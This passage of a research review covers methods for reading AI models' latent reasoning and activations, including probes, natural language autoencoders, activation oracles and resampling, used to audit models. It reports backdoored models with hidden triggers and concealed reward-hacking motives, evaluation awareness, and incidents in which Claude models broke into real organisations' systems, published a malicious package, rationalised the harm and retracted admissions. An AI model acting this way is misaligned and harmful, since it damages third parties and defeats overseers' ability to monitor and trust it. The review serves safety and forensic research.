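A model with continuous thoughts can use both the question and the vectors when it produces its answer. It may therefore work out the answer from the question alone, even if someone can read the right steps in the vectors. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes the same reservation about looped models. It treats a high logit-lens score as evidence of what a vector represents, and uses separate interventions to test whether the model relies on it.

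Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models need their latent reasoning by ending it early, after zero to five vectors. In arithmetic, every model needed some of its vectors. On two logic tasks, where the model had to follow rules such as "every cat is a carnivore", it almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Comparable models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it.

On these logic tasks, Coconut had still beaten models that answer immediately, but it had also been trained on worked solutions and they had not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed this advantage by training models that could each answer immediately, write out their steps or use vectors. Coconut's lead on the logic tasks disappeared, and CODI's shrank to at most 0.4 points. Even in arithmetic, using vectors clearly helped only one of four such models, by 5.9 points.

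Hao and colleagues suggested a more ambitious explanation, that Coconut succeeds at logic because it explores many paths at once. Their evidence was that the decoded probabilities were spread over several possible paths at first and then concentrated on paths that led to the target. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model trained on the same schedule as Coconut but given learned tokens, identical for every question, instead of fed-back vectors. In arithmetic, the control model's decoded numbers matched known intermediate results more often than CODI's did, yet it solved only 26.4% of the problems, while CODI solved 41.8%.

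The control shows that the pattern doesn't depend on feeding vectors back, but the numbers may still be useful. The control model can also calculate at the positions of its extra tokens, and it did somewhat worse when Aswal and colleagues removed those tokens. By contrast, when they removed the continuous thoughts from a Coconut model whose training schedule they had disturbed, its arithmetic score rose from 30.8% to 39.1%.

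Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, located the useful vectors more precisely. They trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If the chain starts from 7 and the new numbers are 3 and 4, the first step gives 22 and the second gives 89, which leaves a remainder of 39. Using the logit lens, they found the intermediate result, 22 in this example, at all six latent positions.

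They then used activation patching, running the model on a question with a wrong number and inserting activations from a run with the right number. This restored about 80% of the lost accuracy at the first latent position, and about 70% at the second in the earlier layers. It restored nothing at the later positions, although a decoder could still read the intermediate result there. These results are good evidence that early continuous thoughts can affect the model's answer, but they also show that a decoder can find a number the model no longer needs.

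With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead of 50, the readable steps mostly vanished and accuracy fell. They attribute this to how much the model has to store, since dividing by 50 often makes earlier numbers irrelevant, while with a prime nearly every number still affects the result.

### Swapping, removing and zeroing

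A direct way to test whether the content of the vectors matters is to replace them with vectors from another problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with models of seven to eight billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2. The table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after the swap.

| Model | Written reasoning swapped | Continuous thoughts swapped |
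|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's vectors are placeholders. That is a fair description of these models, but they learned to use continuous thoughts on one of the logic tasks for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the vectors unnecessary, so training may never have required them to rely on the vectors. Aswal and colleagues found the opposite in arithmetic. When they corrupted a question, restoring the original vectors at all latent positions together brought the outputs of Coconut and CODI closer to the originals than restoring any other part of the run did.

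Removing the vectors is a weaker test than swapping them. *CALR* (2026) reports that the accuracy of RoT, a visual latent reasoning system, fell from 43% to 1% when researchers removed its vectors or replaced them with random ones. Accuracy was 42% with another problem's vectors and 43% with the same vectors for every problem. RoT needed suitable vectors in those positions, but they didn't have to contain anything about the problem. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chemistry, compares this to a soft prompt, a fixed sequence of learned vectors that improves a model's answers without depending on the question. If the content matters, using another molecule's vectors should lower the score or shift the answer towards that molecule.

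Replacing vectors with zeros can also give misleading results. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to play chess using continuous thoughts. After reinforcement learning, 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing its thoughts with random noise or one fixed vector made no measurable difference, and removing them did only mild damage, but replacing them with zeros cut legal moves to 9%. The model had presumably never encountered a vector of zeros, so the collapse is weak evidence about what its thoughts contained.

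In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one latent step at a time with zeros in Coconut and CODI models of up to four billion parameters. In arithmetic, this changed roughly 10% to 20% of answers in several models, and sometimes more. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some of these changes may come from the zeros themselves rather than from losing the step's content, but that would not easily explain why some steps mattered much more than others.

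Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, most of the influence passed from each step to the next, but in latent reasoning it often skipped steps. In Coconut, early vectors frequently affected the last one directly. An investigator who decodes six vectors and reads them in order may therefore describe a line of argument that the model didn't follow.

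Better training might make the decoded steps more trustworthy. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) presents a model with its own decoder for its latent thoughts. The decoder produced every expected intermediate result, in order, on about half of the questions. When the researchers edited a question to change an intermediate value, the decoded text usually contained the new value. The answer also changed accordingly far more often than in the comparison models.

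### A probe for misaligned reasoning

Investigators care more about an agent's intentions than its arithmetic. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a Coconut version of GPT-2 on descriptions of social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee also planted two trigger tokens. The arming trigger appeared with immoral reasoning during training, and the release trigger allowed an immoral answer only when the arming trigger was also present. Ramjee then tested the model on 1,000 new situations.

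| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning taught in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

With only the arming trigger, the model's answers look almost as harmless as usual, although one more token would make most of them immoral. Ramjee tried to detect this state with linear probes, one for each of the six latent positions. Ramjee trained them on prompts with both triggers and prompts with only the release trigger, for which the model's answers differ. The probes then had the harder task of distinguishing prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, in situations they hadn't seen. The first probe classified 89.4% correctly, the third 78.3% and the sixth 58.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

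Ramjee's explanation is that the model plans something immoral in its early vectors, then suppresses it as it moves towards a harmless answer. If so, a monitor should look at the start of the latent reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned to detect traces of the arming trigger, which appeared in every armed prompt and no others, in both training and testing. Such traces could also fade over six steps. Training a model with two arming triggers, then training the probes on one and testing them on the other, would help separate these explanations.

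Even 89.4% accuracy would be too low for routine monitoring. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 runs are armed and the probe is equally accurate on armed and unarmed runs. It would catch about 89 armed runs and raise about 10,600 false alarms, so only one alarm in 120 would be real. The probe would be more useful after an incident, when an investigator already has a particular run to examine.

### Looped models

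Looped models seem easier to read because every pass ends at the same layer, so a researcher can see which word the model would have output if it had stopped there. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* gives an example from Huginn, the looped model by Geiping and colleagues. When the model was given 732 + 359, its top prediction for the third digit was 0 until the 22nd loop and then changed to 9, giving the correct answer, 1091.

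Such changes in the favoured token are uncommon in most looped models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* compares eight of them, six of which settled 76% to 89% of their answer tokens in the first loop. The favoured token changed about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. Huginn was an exception, settling only a third of its tokens in the first loop.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Huginn using two decoders, the ordinary logit lens and the coda lens, which passes the vector through the model's last two layers before decoding it. On one vector from an arithmetic problem, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At another layer, the logit lens returned mostly numbers and the coda lens returned words like "clarification".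 An investigator cannot determine from the vectors alone which lens to trust.

Lu and colleagues then used the better lens at each layer on 67 simple sums that Huginn got right, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked in steps, 6 should have become prominent before 7. Instead, the intermediate and final answers both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. This is limited evidence against latent steps in looped models, because Huginn is not good at arithmetic. It solved only 19% of the full set of sums, and under 5% of GSM8k problems without written reasoning.

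A newer decoder, the Jacobian lens, takes into account what the remaining layers do to a vector. Researchers measure how a small change in the vector h would change a later vector h_later, and average this over many texts:

J = average of ∂h_later / ∂h

The Jacobian lens multiplies a vector h by a Jacobian J, then applies the logit lens to the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this measures how the vector influences the model's outputs, while the logit lens alone mainly estimates the next token. The Jacobian lens still returns single tokens.

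Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, adapted the lens to Huginn and Ouro. In one prompt, they asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", so the model had to infer Italy without being given the name. When they aimed the lens at Ouro's final output, it returned only punctuation for the first three of the four loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop found meaningful content from the second loop onwards. An auditor using only the first lens could have concluded that the early loops were empty.

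This seems to happen because Ouro converts its state into something close to a word at the end of each loop and then rebuilds the details. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, that each of Ouro's loops repeats the stages an ordinary model goes through once. This also affects causal tests, where Wang and Reid had to repeat an edit in every remaining loop because Ouro otherwise restored the original content. In Huginn, both readings and edits worked only within about two loops.

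In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used linear probes to predict whether a version of Ouro would answer a logic question correctly. After 48 tokens of written reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, the probe ranked a random correct attempt above a random wrong one 75.8% of the time. Ranking attempts by the model's confidence in its tokens was right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the probe's success came from recognising hard questions. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe still chose correctly 74% of the time, but a language model that read only the written tokens did about as well. An auditor would therefore have gained little from the internal states here.

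### How far the results stretch

Most of these models have between 124 million and eight billion parameters and take five or six latent steps, whereas an agent might take thousands. The tests on looped models cover an even narrower range of models. According to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), Ouro is the only open family that can both reason well and run with different numbers of loops.

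A model's training matters more than its size for decoding its thoughts. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which probably encouraged them to store familiar intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models with a weaker link to language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. If a developer trained an agent's latent reasoning purely by reward, neither the developer nor an auditor would have written steps to compare it with.

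Arithmetic also suits these decoders unusually well. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method works only when every number in the question and solution is a single token, but an agent's reason for an action, such as "nobody checks this account", takes several words. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into whole sentences, could help. A probe could look for the general idea, but researchers would first need reliable examples of agents that had it, and Ramjee had to plant such examples.

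Researchers are already building such agents. *MIRAGE* (2026) adapts Coconut's method for agents that operate mobile devices. The causal tests would transfer to such an agent better than the decoded words would, since anyone with the weights and saved vectors can swap in vectors from another run and see whether the next action changes. If the purchasing agent still paid the wrong supplier after a swap, the words decoded from its vectors would explain little. If the payment changed, the auditor would know that the vectors mattered. But even if the logit lens had returned "Haldane" just before the payment, the auditor wouldn't know whether the agent had confused the two suppliers or deliberately chosen the wrong one, because "Haldane" would appear in both cases.

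## Translating a production model's activations into sentences

If a reliable decoder returned "this account belongs to someone else, but nobody will check" instead of the single word "Haldane", an auditor would have good evidence that the purchasing agent chose the wrong supplier on purpose. Two kinds of decoder produce whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question, and an activation oracle answers a specific question about one or more activations. Both are language models, so they can also write convincing sentences that aren't true.

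### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic build an autoencoder from three copies of the model they want to examine (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They leave the first copy, the target, unchanged and take activations from it. They train the second, the verbaliser, to turn an activation into text, and the third, the reconstructor, to turn that text back into an activation.

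The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would normally be. It writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces its best guess at the activation, ĥ. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and measure the squared distance between the original and the guess:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

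If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), each entry is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Before training, the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small reconstruction error, without anyone marking the explanations as right or wrong. At the same time, they train the reconstructor to predict the activations more accurately from the same explanations.

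The usual score compares the average error with the error from guessing the mean activation every time:

share of variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error when guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.4, an autoencoder with an average error of 0.08 scores 0.8. The Claude autoencoders scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after the summaries alone, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after training.

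The verbaliser and reconstructor could in theory develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by rewording the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

### Why a false explanation can reconstruct well

The reconstructor needs text that narrows down the activation, and false text can do that. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the target's input stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but the explanation still conveys that the input gives a performer's real name, which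 presumably helps the reconstructor.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training therefore tests whether an explanation identifies an activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar decoder by Chalnev. The decoder's explanations were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

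Training can also fail to reward true statements. In an example by Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly describes it as horizontal rules out half of the possibilities. But if the reconstructor then predicts "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is 2, the same as with no explanation. Lek and colleagues designed a training method that rewards such partial information, and it slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

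They also checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations either contradicted the text that the target had read or had no support in it. Even so, another model that saw only the explanations picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time. Some unsupported claims may be true of the model, since the text it read doesn't contain its plans, but that doesn't explain the invented names.

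More training doesn't reliably make the sentences more accurate. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open-weight models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude. In their tests, broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. These patterns come from claims about the text, which researchers can check. Auditors mostly want to know what the model was planning or believed, and nobody has shown that the patterns hold for claims about plans or beliefs.

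### Checking the explanations in the Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, the user gave it a simple sum with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model noticed the conflict at that point, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

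The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, and it outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's result. This is good evidence that the model calculated the answer early, but much weaker evidence about deception, since a model could calculate 491 early and still deliberately hide the conflict.

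Another case offers firmer support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The decoder's explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the reply and before any obvious clue in the message. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which are evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the decoder.

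The reconstructor also makes it possible to test an explanation by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the explanation at one token of the system prompt, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, Δ, to the model's own activation:

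h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. This suggests the explanation had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile and seemed impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

### Suspicions and hidden motives

Autoencoders can be used to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations.

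Nobody can observe a model's suspicion directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the measured suspicion. Pushing the activations towards a direction associated with testing raised it, and pushing them away lowered it. The method can still miss a lot. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer responses than a search of the written text, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell in the short passages where the model expressed suspicion.

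Researchers can also plant a motive in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fabricated research about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Its developers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind such habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools.

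The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and the result depended on reading the right layer. With activations from just before the model's midpoint, the explanations mentioned reward-model bias. With activations from two-thirds of the way up, they mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor who read only the later layer could have reported a list of quirks without identifying their common cause.

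### Asking an activation a question

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a model to answer questions about activations. The researcher writes a question with placeholder tokens in it, such as "? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", and adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h_i at each placeholder:

h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there. Training uses about a million examples with known answers. The oracle learns to answer questions about a system prompt, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after the activations it receives. For a model with eight billion parameters, training takes about ten hours on one high-end chip.

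The main tests used models with hidden training. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, a model followed secret encoded instructions. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

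One test used models that had learned facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, while the models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly. Asking directly is therefore worth trying first if the model is unlikely to withhold the answer. Even for secrets, making the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is..." sometimes worked as well as the oracle or better.

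Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports tests of whether an oracle could tell if a model was about to answer A or B. Given one case of each, the oracle ranked them correctly 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points either way. They also consider an oracle's mistakes harder to spot than an autoencoder's, because the question suggests a plausible answer. For example, the question "Did the agent know the account was wrong?" already suggests that the agent knew.

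### Before an auditor cites a decoded sentence

If a decoder's output for the wrong payment includes "hiding the transfer to Haldane", the auditor needs to know how often the decoder produces such phrases when the agent isn't hiding anything before relying on it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report one of the few such error rates. They tested Qwen3-8B on 62 office tasks that it couldn't complete, and kept the cases where it made up the missing information without admitting it. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model knew it was making things up. When the model hadn't made anything up, about 1% of explanations wrongly indicated that it had.

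At a false-accusation rate of 1%, a set of 50 explanations would contain at least one false accusation about 40% of the time if the errors were independent. An auditor who reads many explanations and quotes the worst may therefore be quoting an error. To guard against this, the auditor should choose the positions before reading any explanations and report every explanation, including those that mention nothing suspicious.

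The error rate also has to come from similar cases. For the payment, the auditor could run the agent many times, planting an instruction to divert money in half the runs and an easily confused pair of supplier names in the other half. Someone who doesn't know which runs are which would then judge the decoder's output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle on a model built to recognise tests without writing that it does. The researchers ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", then ask again with the two words swapped, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last. Planted facts are a fairly easy test, since a motive that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to read than one that arose by itself.

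A decoder's error rates depend on how it is trained. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by briefly rewarding the verbaliser for statements that another model could verify. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, which makes them less likely to be false but also less useful as evidence. Ordinary training also eventually made the explanations worse at identifying when a book was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

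Statements about causes need particular caution. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour changes. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misdescribed the function. Bazzani and Mossing note that autoencoders did not help predict the effects of such edits any better than the transcript alone. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better decoder wouldn't help, and an auditor who wants to claim a cause has to rerun the agent with the suspected cause removed.

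Agreement between an autoencoder and an oracle is weaker evidence than it seems, because both usually start as copies of the same model and both may recover the text the model read and guess the rest. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* finds that decoders of this kind can pass common benchmarks without access to the target's internals. A simple control is to give another language model only the transcript and ask it for an explanation. If it gives the same explanation, the decoder has added no information beyond what the transcript already provides.

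Decoders sometimes pass a version of this control. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess things like an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the essay, so the explanations contained information it couldn't otherwise report. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the essays alone, so an auditor should run the control with the strongest model available. Attribution graphs, probes and searches of the training data provide more independent support because they fail in different ways.

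The decoder should also work on the version of the model that acted, but it doesn't always have to be trained on that version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoders transferred well between versions of Claude, though they didn't study this carefully. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked on models that had received extra training, even though the oracles had not been trained on those models' activations. Training on the exact version can also backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on the activations of models with extra training can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor could keep one decoder from before the model's last round of training and one from after it, and measure both decoders' error rates on the version that caused the incident. The developer would have to save these decoders with the replay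 package, since a decoder retrained later may describe the same activation differently.

### Monitors in production, and models that think in vectors

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic has also investigated several incidents involving Claude, where the central question was often what the model was "thinking". Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Errors are more serious in an incident report, where they could blame the wrong company,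 than in a monitor, where a false alarm takes someone a few minutes to check.

The computation required also limits how much a monitor or an auditor can read. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained millions. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. This made invented information easier to detect, because signs of it persisted over many tokens, as long as the averaging window was no longer than the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mostly at a single token. Averaging could also hide a decision to pay the wrong account if signs of it were just as brief.

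These studies tried autoencoders and oracles only on ordinary Claude, Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Apertus models, not on a model that reasons in continuous thoughts. Bazzani and Mossing came closest when they made Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately and read the activation just before the answer. They counted an explanation as a success if it mentioned a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula", but the model may have used a different one.

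An auditor with saved continuous thoughts could recompute the activations and pass them to an existing autoencoder. But these activations would fall outside the verbaliser's training data, which came from the target reading text. The auditor also couldn't use the easiest check for invented details, comparing the explanation with the words at that point in the transcript. A developer could instead train an autoencoder on the continuous thoughts themselves, since reconstruction needs no labels. Coconut's arithmetic would be a sensible place to start, because researchers could edit the questions, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, and see whether the explanations changed to match.

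## Re-running an agent to find out why it acted

An investigator who suspects that a piece of evidence led an agent to act can change that evidence, restart the model from the same point in its recorded run, and count how often it still takes the same action. This technique, called resampling, tests a cause directly, which reading an activation can't do. It is central to model forensics, which investigates why a model took a particular action after an incident has occurred. In September 2026, Anthropic used resampling and three other methods to reassess incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and as a result withdrew part of its July account of them.

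### The Claude incidents

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register and spent hundreds of actions trying to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One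 company's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. When the exercise shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours, the model went looking for it and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped after recognising a real company's name. Anthropic found three such cases, including these two, in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

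Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It explained that the models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. For Mythos 5, the evidence was its chain of thought, in which it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

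In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models showed two kinds of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence so as to justify carrying on). It still found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, whereas METR had six days on site at OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. In July, Anthropic was discussing letting METR sample from the models involved, which METR could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face case.

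### Reading and questioning the model

Anthropic first read the actions and the chain of thought. To check the reasoning, it then showed each tool output from the run to separate instances of the same model, Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, the chain of thought clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It treated the output as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question 27% of the time.

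The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the separate instances whether each output looked real, but nobody had asked the original instance. The original had also read a prompt that described a simulation, so it had a fair reason to interpret ambiguous outputs as simulated. However, a careful reader would have trusted the prompt less as contrary evidence accumulated, and Mythos 5 seems to have trusted it more.

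Anthropic cut off a Mythos 5 transcript at many points, inserted a message from a person asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the answers. Shortly after the model committed to its plan to publish a package on PyPI, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40% after the harness compacted the model's history. The timing suggests that something in the accumulated history was suppressing these acknowledgments, although Anthropic did not isolate the cause.

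The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note the operators would not read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It retracted the admission and insisted everything was simulated in 56% of these cases. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

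A model may also refuse to admit something. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't confess to when asked directly. Leading questions can produce the opposite error. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it didn't cover one. The model may have known this all along, but the second question also makes the right answer fairly obvious.

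### Changing what the model sees

To resample a run, an investigator picks a point just before the action in question, edits the transcript, and lets the model continue many times. A grader, usually another language model, records whether each continuation contains the action. The estimated effect of the edit is a difference between two rates:

effect = share of reruns with the action after the edit − share without the edit

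Both shares are uncertain because the model's choices are partly random. If the true share is p and there are n reruns, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 45% and 30 reruns, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for each share, so a fall from 45% to 35% could easily be chance.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 67, just as it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. In one rerun it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Its behaviour changed only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet.

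| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target company was years old | Engaged with the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
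| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the company's system forbidding access | Engaged with it in 23% of reruns, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never engaged with it |

The Opus 4.7 results show how resampling can separate two causes that look the same in an event log. The model had already written that the company was real, so more proof of this did not change its behaviour, but signs that it lacked permission did. To prevent a repeat, a developer would therefore do better to state what the model may attack than to make real systems easier to recognise.

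Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. Whether the system was real may have made little difference to it unless it was certain, or it may have judged a simulation much more likely and accepted the remaining risk. Another experiment suggests that it also tended to continue what it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder.

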